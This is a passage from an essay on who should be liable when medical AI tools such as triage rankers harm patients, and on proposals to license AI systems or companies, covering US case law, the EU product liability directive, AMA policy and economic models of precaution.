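By this test, a hospital that never tried its tool on past cases looks careless, because checking a few hundred cases takes little effort. The family must still show that the check would have caught the fault. If the fault affects one patient in a thousand, a check of 300 cases would probably have missed it, so skipping the check may not have caused the death, even if it was careless.

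The developer has never dealt with the patient, so the family must first show that the developer owed him a duty of care. Courts often ask whether the harm was foreseeable. Anthropic lists triage as a high-risk use in its policy, so it could hardly argue that a triage accident was unforeseeable.

Malpractice is negligence by a professional, and the profession's own practice largely sets the standard of care. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes an older analysis that found essentially no cases on medical AI. That analysis worked through eight scenarios and concluded that doctors would face liability only if they departed from that standard.

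For untested uses, this standard discourages doctors from following a model's unusual advice. A doctor who ignores such advice when it is correct is fairly safe, because she has done what her colleagues would do, but she is exposed to liability if she follows it and it turns out to be wrong. Her safest course is to use the model only to confirm what she would have done anyway, which wastes much of its value. A triage nurse is also exposed if a competent nurse would have moved the bleeding man forward whatever the list showed, although the hospital generally has to pay for its employees' negligence.

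### Defects and foreseeable misuse

Under American product liability law, a maker can be liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. A product can be defective because one item was made wrong, because the whole design is unreasonably dangerous, or because the warnings are inadequate. Every customer of a chat model gets much the same software, so design and warnings matter most.

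A maker also has to plan for foreseeable misuse. People stand on chairs, so a chair has to hold someone standing on it. By the same reasoning, a developer can't defend itself just by saying it never intended its model for triage. But the family would usually have to describe a safer design. The model could refuse to rank patients, though it would then also refuse a lot of harmless sorting. It could instead state in its answer that nobody has tested it for this purpose, which would interfere less with harmless uses and might have made the nurse look again.

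Many American courts don't treat a failure to test as a wrong in itself. The plaintiff has to show that a test would have revealed a danger the developer should have fixed or warned about. A developer that never tests its model for triage leaves that research to the plaintiff and avoids creating evidence against itself, as it would if it tested and found a problem.

### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

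Drug makers also have the protection of the learned-intermediary rule. A maker can usually meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor, who knows the patient and chooses the treatment. In the surgical robot case, Washington's supreme court limited this protection by requiring the maker to warn the hospital as well.

The rule could help a developer whose model advises a dermatologist about a rash, because she can understand a warning and act on it. It fits the triage tool less well, because a nurse with a full waiting room has no time to weigh a warning against each ranking. A patient using a health chatbot at home has no intermediary. New Jersey's supreme court made an exception to the rule in 1999 for drugs that companies advertise directly to patients, and its reasoning would apply easily to such a chatbot.

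The developer also has little to put in the warning. The maker of an epilepsy drug can list the side effects from its trials, while a developer that has never evaluated its model for triage can only tell the hospital that it hasn't. That is useful, but the hospital still doesn't know which patients the model is likely to rank too low.

### Joshua Sampson's heart tests

Courts have had few chances to apply these rules to medical software, but the Alabama Supreme Court did so in May 2023. *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, available on Justia, concerns Joshua Sampson, who was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December, and the family wanted to know who else had it.

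Two family doctors owned the clinic and licensed a screening program from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees typed them into its software. The software compared the measurements with set limits and produced a report marking them normal or abnormal. No independent doctor reviewed the report before HeartWise returned it. The clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care" under the license agreement.

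Sampson's report listed the ultrasound measurements of his left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, as normal. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that he didn't believe HeartWise had received the images, and that nobody had interpreted them before Sampson died. In September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson. According to his mother, the nurse practitioner advised him to lose weight, exercise and give up tobacco, and told him he was otherwise healthy. On October 5 he collapsed at home and died. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital condition in which the heart muscle thickens.

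His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and the doctors. The trial court dismissed everything before trial.

On appeal, she argued that HeartWise owed her husband a duty of care because it could foresee that a mistake in its report would injure a patient. The supreme court agreed that such a mistake was foreseeable, but it also considered which mistakes were HeartWise's responsibility. The license required HeartWise to enter the data correctly and supply accurate limits, and she had not alleged that it failed to do either. She had alleged that it misread the tests and missed the diagnosis, but reading the tests and making the diagnosis were the doctors' tasks. Her lawyers also suggested that HeartWise had designed the program badly, but they had not alleged this in the complaint, and her experts had not testified to it. Alabama's malpractice statute governs claims about medical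 care, and both sides agreed that HeartWise was not a health care provider under it.

HeartWise therefore won on negligence. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, writes that the developer escaped liability because its license left final decisions to doctors. But gaps in the complaint and the evidence also mattered, and the court revived a claim that HeartWise's advertising was fraudulent. The company's brochure promised that its assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", and the family had probably looked at its website together. One justice dissented on this point, noting that Sampson had written "Sister" on the clinic's form when asked how he had heard of the program. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, who had never asked the trial court to dismiss them.

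The most relevant evidence on untested uses came from the widow's own cardiologist, who testified that the program suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. He blamed the clinic and said he did not blame HeartWise. Neither the experts nor the court considered whether HeartWise should have refused to process the results of patients that young. HeartWise's own staff entered the data, so it could probably have set an age limit, which the maker of a pill can't do.

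The license would probably protect a chat model's developer less. HeartWise's software compared numbers with limits and left the interpretation to the doctors. A model that ranks patients does some of the interpreting, so its developer can't as easily argue that the hospital exercised all the judgment.

### A later ruling on chatbots

The best-known later ruling on a developer's liability comes from outside medicine. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to go ahead with most of her lawsuit against Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with its chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. This was an early ruling and did not establish that the company was liable.

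Bettelheim quotes Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, who thinks American courts are starting to hold AI companies responsible for how their systems behave. Hilbert says "you can't just hold the end user responsible". The Alabama ruling shows that much still depends on what the injured person's lawyers choose to allege.

### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles some of the questions that American courts are still deciding. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. A 1985 directive still covers older products. A substantial update counts as a new product, so the large chat models may come under the new rules fairly soon.

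Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on the customer's computer or over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the publisher of an e-book that gives a wrong dose is not liable under these rules. A chatbot's answer resembles both software and information, and courts will have to decide how to classify it. A ranking that a hospital's software produces from patient records looks more like part of the software's operation than like published information.

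The injured person has to prove that the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect and that this caused death, injury or certain other losses, but not that anyone was careless. Discrimination alone doesn't count, so if a tool kept patients who speak little of the local language waiting longer but injured none of them, they would have to claim under another law.

Several of the rules are stricter about untested uses than American law. Courts must consider any reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer gains little by listing uses its model is not meant for. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. A developer that never evaluated its model for triage therefore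 could not rely on its ignorance of a fault that existing methods would have revealed.

The directive also makes it easier for injured people to prove their claims. If a company withholds relevant evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, for example by lacking the logs the law requires. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Companies can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

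### When the hospital becomes the manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then puts it into service, becomes its manufacturer for the purposes of the directive. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee.
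- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

A hospital that retrains a chat model on its own triage notes could meet both. A hospital that only writes a prompt has given the model a new purpose but arguably has not modified it. Under the directive, a manufacturer can also be someone who makes a product for their own use, so a hospital that connects a model to its records and builds a ranking tool may be a manufacturer whether or not it has modified the model. Public funding does not exempt the hospital, because the directive covers products made to provide a publicly funded service.

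If the model inside the tool was defective, the developer is liable too, and the patient can claim the whole amount from either the developer or the hospital. Whichever pays can try to recover a share from the other. The developer avoids liability if it proves that the fault came from the design of the hospital's tool. It can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that a nurse missed the mistake or by citing an "as is" clause in the hospital's contract. If the hospital had built on a free model published outside any commercial activity, the patient would have no claim against the model's maker under the directive.

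Patients of a hospital that is not a manufacturer must rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with such claims, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist in the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility along the chain from developer to user. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that by late October the Parliament's centrist parties disagreed about bringing liability rules back. A Green member argued that harmful technology should not be excused as innovation, giving the example of a phone charger that explodes at home.

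### What American doctors want

On October 29, 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a brief on who should be liable when clinical AI harms a patient. The AMA's main principle is that responsibility should follow authority, information and the ability to prevent harm. Doctors, developers and the organizations that deploy AI would each have their own duties, as Vaidya (2026) explains in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The AMA objects to making doctors the safeguard against AI's mistakes because they don't control much of how companies build AI and hospitals introduce it. The brief also criticises indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Such clauses can make a customer pay for claims against the vendor.

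The principle is sensible, but it doesn't settle cases where authority and information belong to different parties. In the triage example, the hospital has the authority to start and stop the tool, but the developer holds some of the information about it. Either could prevent some of the errors, so the principle makes both responsible without determining how much each should pay.

In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect doctors who use an AI product as intended if it injures a patient. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organization to answer for the resulting errors. This extends an older policy, reported by Nashville Medical News, that whoever mandates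 the use of AI should bear the liability. The older policy also held that developers of autonomous clinical systems are best placed to manage the risk of their systems failing and must accept liability for it.

The other groups also want someone else to bear more of the burden. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform, because flaws are hard to find in opaque systems. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices. It opposes post-sale monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Neither position directly addresses lawsuits, but monitoring produces much of the evidence a lawsuit would need.

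### What "as intended" leaves out

The AMA's November policy works best for a product with a written purpose, such as UpDoc. A doctor who prescribes the app to an adult with type 2 diabetes and follows the instructions has used it as intended, but one who prescribes it to a 17-year-old has not, and would presumably have no protection under the proposed laws.

For a general chat model, a doctor's protection depends a lot on how courts read "as intended." If the phrase refers to the developer's stated purpose, doctors will rarely qualify, because developers typically state that their models are not for medical advice. A developer could then widen a doctor's liability by adding a line to its terms. If the phrase covers any task that a model sold for general use can attempt, the protection applies to almost any use, including when a doctor trusts an answer she had no way to check.

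A standing AMA policy, which AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026) quotes, has better wording. Under the policy, regulators should consider a system's "intended and reasonably expected use(s)" when deciding how to oversee it. If the liability laws used this phrase, a developer couldn't exclude an obvious use by disclaiming it. Doctors would be covered when they asked a model about drug interactions, an expected use, but perhaps not when they asked it to read a heart trace from a photograph.

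Even this version protects a doctor who makes an ordinary choice carelessly. Off-label prescribing shows that a use can be common without evidence to support it. Protection could instead depend on whether the doctor could check the tool's answer and did. A doctor who stopped reviewing the tool's suggestions after a few months would then lose protection.

The proposed laws would protect doctors, but nurses usually work the triage desk. If the hospital requires nurses to follow the ranking, the AMA's reason for protecting doctors applies equally to them.

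### Who can prevent the errors most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions, which minimizes the combined cost of accidents and their prevention.

Invented figures for the triage tool illustrate the argument. Suppose the hospital ranks 10,000 patients a year, the tool makes a serious error in 0.4% of cases, and each error causes $50,000 of harm. That is 40 errors and $2 million of harm a year. The table compares three precautions, each taken alone for one year.

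| Precaution | Cost | Errors prevented | Harm prevented | Net result for one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests the model for triage | $5,000,000 | 10 (25%) | $500,000 | loss of $4,500,000 |
| Hospital validates the tool on its own cases | $300,000 | 20 (50%) | $1,000,000 | gain of $700,000 |
| Nurses check the rankings | $200,000 | 12 (30%) | $600,000 | gain of $400,000 |

If only one hospital uses the model for triage, local validation is the best value and the developer's test costs more than it is worth. But the developer pays for its test only once, so the test breaks even when ten hospitals use the model for triage.

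Precautions are worth less in combination, because each has fewer errors left to prevent. Suppose each removes the same share of the remaining errors as it would remove alone. After the hospital validates the tool, 20 errors are left, and the nurses catch 6 of them. Their checks save $300,000 and cost $200,000, so they are still worth having. The developer's test would then remove a quarter of the remaining 14 errors, saving each hospital $175,000, and would break even at 29 hospitals instead of ten. With 100 hospitals, the test would cost each of them $50,000, and using all three precautions would be the cheapest arrangement.

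Which party can prevent harm most cheaply depends on how common the use is. When only a few hospitals have thought of a use, the hospital can do so most cheaply. A developer that had to pay for harm from every such use would probably forbid them, since it could never recover the cost of testing. Once hundreds of hospitals have adopted a use, testing by the developer is worth the cost, and leaving the use untested is hard to justify.

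The result depends on the figures. Validation prevents $100 of harm per patient, so a $300,000 validation would cost more than the harm it prevents in a department with fewer than 3,000 patients a year, although several small hospitals could share the cost. The hospital may also have to repeat the validation whenever the developer replaces the model.

The calculation also counts harm to patients as if the hospital paid for it. Without liability, the hospital pays only for the precautions. With liability, it still pays for harm only when a patient sues and wins, and someone who waited too long may never learn that a model ranked him low. With these figures, validation saves the hospital money only if it pays for at least 30% of the harm, and nurse checks only if it pays for at least a third. If it expects to pay for less than 30%, liability gives it no financial reason to take either precaution,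 and a rule requiring them beforehand would do more for patients.

### Will anyone still check?

Calabresi's argument has another problem when two parties can both prevent errors, because making one pay may lead the other to stop trying. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, analyse this problem with a formal model of a developer and a human decision-maker, whom they call the operator.

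The operator chooses between a safe action, with no gain and no harm, and a risky one that pays off unless circumstances are bad. The AI gives a recommendation. With probability p its information is reliable and the recommendation is right. Otherwise it is guessing, and is right half the time. Overall it is right with probability

(1 + p) / 2

The developer can spend money to raise p, but the operator can't see how much it has spent. The operator can pay to check the recommendation, and the check exposes a guess with probability m.

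Suppose an AI knows the right recommendation 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, with half of its guesses right. It is then right 90% of the time. If a check catches half of the guesses, the recommendations that pass are right about 94% of the time. If the AI instead knows the right recommendation 98% of the time, the same check raises its accuracy only from 99% to 99.5%. Checking improves accuracy much less when the AI is already very good.

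If the operator is liable, he has the right incentives to check and to choose carefully, but the developer has no reason to improve its product, because customers can't see the improvement and won't pay for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the operator may check too little because the developer will pay for his mistakes. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the operator should be liable only when it is important to get him to check, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough to do without checking. In between, an improvement in the technology can make things worse by ending checks that were still worth doing.

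This supports making the hospital liable for a new, untested use. In the invented example, the local precautions prevent more harm than the developer's test, and the hospital has less reason to pay for them if the developer will cover the damages. The same reasoning also supports moving liability towards the developer as the use becomes common and the model gets better at it.

The formal model leaves out some features of the waiting room. It has only one operator, so it omits the savings from many hospitals sharing one test. It also treats the hospital and the nurse as one actor, although the hospital decides whether she has time to check. And triage has no safe action, because somebody has to go first.

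De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the developer is liable unless the operator failed to check. This leaves even fewer situations in which the operator alone should be liable, but a court has to be able to find out whether the operator checked. A hospital could use validation records and logs of overruled rankings as evidence, and a European hospital will have to keep some of them anyway. A doctor who typed a question into her own phone may have no evidence beyond her word.

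Disclosure could also give developers some reason to invest in safety, even if hospitals bore all the liability. De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier research in which making users solely liable gives the best result, provided that users can afford to pay damages and can see how much the maker has invested in safety. If developers published their triage test results, hospitals could choose the more accurate model and pay more for it.

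Neither condition holds for someone at home asking a chatbot about chest pain. She already bears most of the harm from a wrong answer, so making her legally responsible would give her no more reason to be careful. She is also likely to check the answer poorly, as the experiment by Bean and colleagues showed. The company that runs the chatbot is the only other party able to prevent the error. If it had to pay for every wrong suggestion, it would probably stop answering medical questions. A narrower duty would be easier to justify, such as liability when the chatbot fails to tell someone who describes a clear emergency to go to hospital. A developer can test its model for this failure before release.

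## Could a license decide which new uses are allowed?

A medical license lets a doctor judge which cases she can handle. The state checks her ability before granting it and can punish her if she falls short. Several recent proposals would apply the same idea to AI. A regulator would examine a general model, or the company that runs it, and would no longer have to approve each use separately.

A license could spare the small hospital some of the testing it can't easily do. But the proposals differ on what to license, and most would still bar the hospital from using the model to rank patients in its waiting room until someone had tested it on that task.

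### What a medical license does

Many American states began to license doctors in the late 19th century, when patients had little protection from quack remedies and badly trained practitioners. The Supreme Court upheld licensing in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), after the state refused to accept the diploma of a man who had been treating patients for years.

A modern doctor earns a degree from an accredited school, passes a national examination in three steps, and then spends at least a year, usually several, treating patients under supervision. The examination can cover only a sample of medicine, but during the supervised years senior doctors see how she behaves when a patient is confused or when she is tired.

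A clinician's license sets her scope of practice, meaning the services she may perform. A doctor's scope covers nearly all of medicine. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants have narrower scopes, and many need an agreement with a supervising or collaborating doctor. Hospitals add their own limits through credentialing, in which they check a doctor's record, grant her privileges for particular procedures and review her results.

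Most states also require continuing education, and many specialists take periodic tests to keep their certification. State boards investigate complaints and can fine a doctor, order retraining, or suspend or revoke her license. The National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register, records such actions, so a doctor who loses her license in one state can't easily start again in another.

Licensing suits a broad ability better than product approval does. The FDA approves a drug's uses one at a time, which is manageable for a pill with three uses but would not be for a doctor who may see thousands of conditions in a career. A medical board tests her on a sample of them, lets others watch her work, and relies on her to notice when a case is beyond her and refer the patient to someone else.

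A doctor's awareness of her own limits is probably the hardest part to reproduce in software. A young doctor who has never treated a snakebite knows that she hasn't, but a chat model may confidently rank patients for a nurse even if nobody has tested it on that task. A licensing test for AI would have to measure how well the model detects such cases, as well as its medical knowledge.

### Licensing the AI system

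Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) propose the closest equivalent to a doctor's license in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. They argue that models with uses across many areas of medicine strain the FDA's system, which has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, adds that one company may build the underlying model, another may retrain it and a third may supply add-ons, so nobody is clearly responsible for the whole.

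Under the plan, a model would first take an "AI national board examination" for each of several predefined competencies. It would then go through a supervised pilot, similar to a residency, at health systems accredited for the purpose. The license would specify which functions the model may perform (such as interpreting images), for which patients, and how independently. It would also state how closely clinicians should supervise each function.

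Each hospital's AI committee would decide which licensed functions to use locally, monitor the results, and switch the model off if performance fell below a set threshold. The model would retake updated tests every year. A digital licensing board would hear complaints and could put a model on probation, demand repairs, or suspend or revoke its license. The board would also publish a database of disciplined models.

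Bressman and colleagues would prefer a new federal board to run the licensing system, but existing bodies could do much of the work. The FDA would keep its premarket role, so developers wouldn't have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards would handle continuing oversight and discipline, and a federal body would keep their standards consistent. According to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, another team with a similar plan wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department. Both teams accept that licensing would require new federal capabilities.

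The list of functions makes this license much narrower than a doctor's. If the board had licensed a model to interpret images and summarise records, the license would not cover ranking patients, and the hospital's committee could not add that use. The wording would determine how many new uses the license allowed. A license to "assess the urgency of adult patients" would cover nearly any emergency department, including many where nobody had tried the model. A license to rank adults with chest pain would cover far fewer cases, with much better evidence for the model's use in them.

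The plan would also make the supervising clinician and the institution liable for higher-risk functions, or where the model held only a restricted license. Liability would shift to the developer as the model gained independence, for example on lower-risk functions. De Chiara and colleagues similarly advise making the operator liable while his checks still matter. But the plan gives a developer some reason to ask for a restricted license and keep a clinician nominally in charge, since the clinician and her hospital would then pay for the errors. Triage would almost certainly count as high-risk, so the small hospital would be liable even for a fault in the model.

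### Licensing the company

The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a template bill for state legislatures, would license a business instead of an AI model. The institute is a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. It published one version of the bill in August and version 2.1 on September 25. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay in Azra Bihorac's publication Nonalgorithmic, describes and criticises the September version. Bihorac helps govern AI in a health system.

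Under the bill, a state could license a company as an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", a category that health care law doesn't yet have. The company could then offer AI services that diagnose, treat, triage or prescribe, sometimes without a human supervising each case. The Cicero Institute presents licensing as the alternative to both bans and unregulated consumer apps. It argues that delaying AI also harms patients, because they already suffer from doctor shortages and long waits.

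Whether a company needs a license depends on how independently its AI acts and how serious the patient's condition is. In the August text, software that only supplies information is always exempt. Software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment is exempt for preventive care and for chronic or non-critical conditions. In critical or time-sensitive cases, it needs a license if people rely on it instead of using independent judgment. Software that acts without supervision always needs a license.

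Under these rules, whether the hospital needed a license for its triage tool would depend on how nurses used it. If they read the ranking and made up their own minds, the hospital would probably be exempt. If they came to follow the list without thinking, the hospital would need a license, even though the software had not changed. Read literally, the bill might also apply to ChatGPT, since it covers any service that people reasonably use for clinical decisions about a particular patient. ChatGPT's advice about chest pain might then require a license, though its advice about a rash would be exempt.

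A new licensee would spend two years in a supervised trial period, which the bill calls a sandbox. The state could limit the number of patients or the places served and require a doctor to confirm a set number of decisions first. To get a full license, the company would have to show that its service did at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider in the same specialty. A company with clear evidence could apply to finish early.

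With a doctor's referral or attestation and the patient's informed consent, the company could go beyond those limits to treat anyone who lived in an area short of health professionals, had several chronic conditions, or couldn't see a suitable clinician within a reasonable time. These patients are often the ones who most need care, but they include a large share of the people a state would want to protect while it was still collecting evidence.

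The bill's most important rule for untested uses limits a licensed service to acts that are consistent with the model's "validated technical specifications, training data, intended use case, and performance parameters", as the company submitted them, and that meet the accepted standard of care. A company that validated its model for skin disease could not use its license to move into emergency triage. However, the company writes the submission, so it could get a broad scope by describing its intended use broadly. The bill also presumes that the AI services it covers are authorized unless someone identifies a specific safety risk backed by data. If nobody has studied a use, there may be no data to show such a risk.

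Other provisions would limit the regulator. The state licensing director would have 90 days to decide on a complete application. If the director missed the deadline, the company would automatically get a temporary license once it swore that it met the insurance, safety and reporting requirements. Any general rule that materially narrowed what licensed services may do would need written findings and approval from two-thirds of a nine-member advisory board appointed by the governor, so four members could block it.

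The bill would also make it harder to investigate errors in services built on general models. A company would have to keep a record of each version of its system for two years so that the state could replay the logic behind a decision. But the bill exempts parts the company can't access, and names general-purpose language models as an example. If the developer had since replaced the model, the state could examine the company's prompt but might never reproduce the mistake.

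The bill is clearer about liability than current law. A company that treated a patient who reasonably relied on its service would owe that patient professional duties and could be sued for failing in them, but in the Alabama heart-test case both sides agreed that HeartWise was not a health care provider. The bill would also require companies to carry malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's and a bond of at least $50,000. During the trial period, however, it would cap damages for pain and suffering and other non-economic harm unless the company had been grossly negligent or worse, so patients could recover less while the services were least proven.

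### Authorizing a single function

The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, published a framework on October 13 for AI agents that take on clinical work. Vaidya (2026) explains in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that these agents can complete multi-step tasks without supervision, so a wrong decision can hurt a patient before any clinician sees it. The framework addresses which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. Its principle is that an agent should get clinical authority only on good evidence, and keep that authority only while it continues to perform well.

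The framework uses the word "licensure", but a footnote that Nonalgorithmic quotes defines it as permission for an AI system to work in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine". For example, an agent that earned the authority to adjust blood pressure drugs for stable patients would have no authority to do anything else.

This approach is closer to product approval than to a doctor's license, and it requires new evidence for each new function. But it loses the main advantage of licensing, which is that nobody has to foresee every task. It also leaves open where one function ends and another begins. For example, a model's use could shift gradually from stable patients to slightly less stable ones without anyone deciding on the change.

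The framework has no legal force, and the AMA itself can't grant or withdraw authority. The AMA's separate brief on liability divides responsibility among developers, health systems and doctors.

### The FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that considers testing AI devices for competence the way examiners test clinicians. It ranks devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. The Cicero bill sorts AI services on almost the same two scales, so the two differ less over which tools are risky than over who should control them.

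Tests of this kind would suit a device that holds open-ended conversations, because a fixed list of inputs and expected outputs covers very little of what it might say. A device that adjusts insulin by itself would presumably rank higher than one that drafts a letter for a doctor to sign, and would face harder tests. But the FDA's authority still depends on the maker's medical purpose, so a developer that disclaimed medical advice might avoid the tests.

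The AMA has called for the FDA to oversee generative AI according to risk, in a way that protects patients and supports innovation. This is compatible with the paper's ranking. AdvaMed prefers the FDA's current methods, which makes some sense for a product like UpDoc, whose language model handles only the conversation. That preference is harder to defend for a device that gives its own medical opinions on an unlimited range of questions.

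Liability would presumably follow existing device law, under which a maker's protection from lawsuits depends on how its device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk device blocks many state lawsuits against its maker. Makers of devices cleared as equivalent to an older product get much less protection under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). If an examined AI device received full approval, an injured patient might find it harder to sue its maker than the maker of a device that had a much weaker review.

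The table sets the four proposals side by side.

| Proposal | What it authorizes | Who decides | Evidence | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | An AI system, for listed functions | Ideally a new federal board, with the FDA and state boards | Examinations, a supervised pilot and yearly retests | Clinician and hospital for high-risk functions, developer as independence grows |
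| Cicero Institute's bill | A company, for the uses it has validated | A state licensing director | Performance at least equal to a prudent human provider's | The company, with a cap on some damages in the trial period |
| AMA framework | One clinical function | The AMA has no power to decide | Evidence for that function and continued good performance | Each party, according to its authority, information and ability to prevent harm |
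| FDA discussion paper | A medical device | The FDA | Possibly tests like those for clinicians | Presumably the parties liable under existing device law |

### The bills so far

No legislature has adopted the Cicero model. Lawmakers introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic. The Iowa Legislature's text used the same definition of a licensed AI company. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of state legislators, has posted the bill as a draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, for its members to debate. Lobbyists are organizing campaigns in several states for the 2027 sessions.

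The AMA is preparing for the same sessions. A resolution submitted in March proposed that the AMA write model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers". In November the AMA announced a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would allow an AI system to prescribe drugs without a human signing off. The state, which regulates medical practice, would have to authorize the system, and the FDA, which regulates the product, would have to approve or clear it. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027. Utah already lets AI systems issue some prescriptions in supervised pilots.

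### Would an examination predict anything?

A 2014 study by John Norcini and colleagues linked doctors' examination scores to their patients' survival. It covered about 61,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania under doctors who had trained abroad. For each standard deviation that a doctor had scored higher on part of the national examination, patients' risk of dying was about 4% lower.

The same reasoning may fail for a model. A person who does well on the examination nearly always has other abilities that it doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient has misunderstood a question. A model can do well without having these abilities, as the experiment by Bean and colleagues showed.

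Supporters of licensing can answer that the supervised pilot is meant to catch this. It probably would catch a good deal, but its results may not apply elsewhere. A doctor keeps her skills when she leaves the hospital that trained her, but much of the benefit of Penda's tool seems to have come from the clinics' coaching and follow-up. A health system chosen for its expertise in AI could run a pilot very well and still be a poor stand-in for a department with two triage nurses. A fairer pilot would include some ordinary hospitals.

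### One model in a thousand hospitals

Licensing a model differs from licensing doctors because every copy of the model has the same flaws. Suppose one doctor in a hundred has a certain dangerous blind spot, and a model has a 1% chance of having it. If 1,000 emergency departments each rely on one doctor, about ten will have the problem. If they all use the model instead, there is a 99% chance that none will have it and a 1% chance that all will. The expected harm is the same, but one mistake by the licensing board in approving the model would affect all 1,000 departments.

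A second opinion is also less useful when it comes from a copy of the same model. If two doctors each miss a certain diagnosis 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it in 1% of cases. If both rely on the same model, they may both miss it in nearly 10% of cases.

An examiner can test a model on 10,000 cases, far more than anyone could ask of a doctor, and the result applies to every copy because the copies are identical. If the model made no dangerous errors, its true rate of such errors on cases of that kind would probably be below 0.03%. It is hard, though, to write and grade so many realistic cases and to keep them secret from developers who could train on them.

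### Retests and new versions

A doctor's knowledge changes slowly, so a test every few years may be enough. But a developer can replace a model several times between the yearly tests that Bressman and colleagues propose, and nobody could be sure that the model in use was as good as the licensed one. A sensible rule would tie the license to a version of the model and require a retest before a new version could replace it.

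Short retests would be unreliable. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and a model's true accuracy is 91%. It would fail a 500-case test by chance about one time in five. A model whose accuracy had slipped to 89% would pass about one time in four. With 10,000 cases, either mistake would happen less than once in a thousand tests. Retesting can therefore work if the tests are long, and this is one of the few ways in which AI should be easier to license than people.

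A new version might have a reliably better average and still do worse with children, so the board would need a large enough sample of each important group. The Cicero bill allows the state to require results for subgroups but doesn't make them mandatory.

### Nothing to lose

A doctor who could lose her license has a reason to be careful, because she could also lose her income and reputation. Software has no career, so revoking its license doesn't punish it. Nonalgorithmic makes a related objection to the Cicero bill. A medical board can examine a licensed doctor, discipline her and ask her to explain a choice. Under the bill, software makes the decision. The state can fine the company, but the doctor it names as medical director is not automatically liable for the result.

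The company has something to lose, and for some purposes the money at stake may be a stronger incentive than one doctor's fear. States already license organizations such as hospitals and pharmacies. The harder problem is whether a regulator would be willing to use its most serious penalty. When a board suspends a doctor, her patients go to her colleagues, but if it suspended a model that 1,000 emergency departments relied on, all of them would have to change their routines the same day, perhaps with nurses who were out of practice at ranking patients themselves.

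Penalties milder than suspension would help. Under the plan by Bressman and colleagues, a board could put a model on probation or require extra safeguards, and a single hospital could withdraw one function. The Cicero bill would require companies to plan for losing their license, though most of its specific requirements concern patient records and insurance. A hospital that wanted suspension to remain a realistic option would need its staff to keep practising how to work without the model.

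### Who would do the examining?

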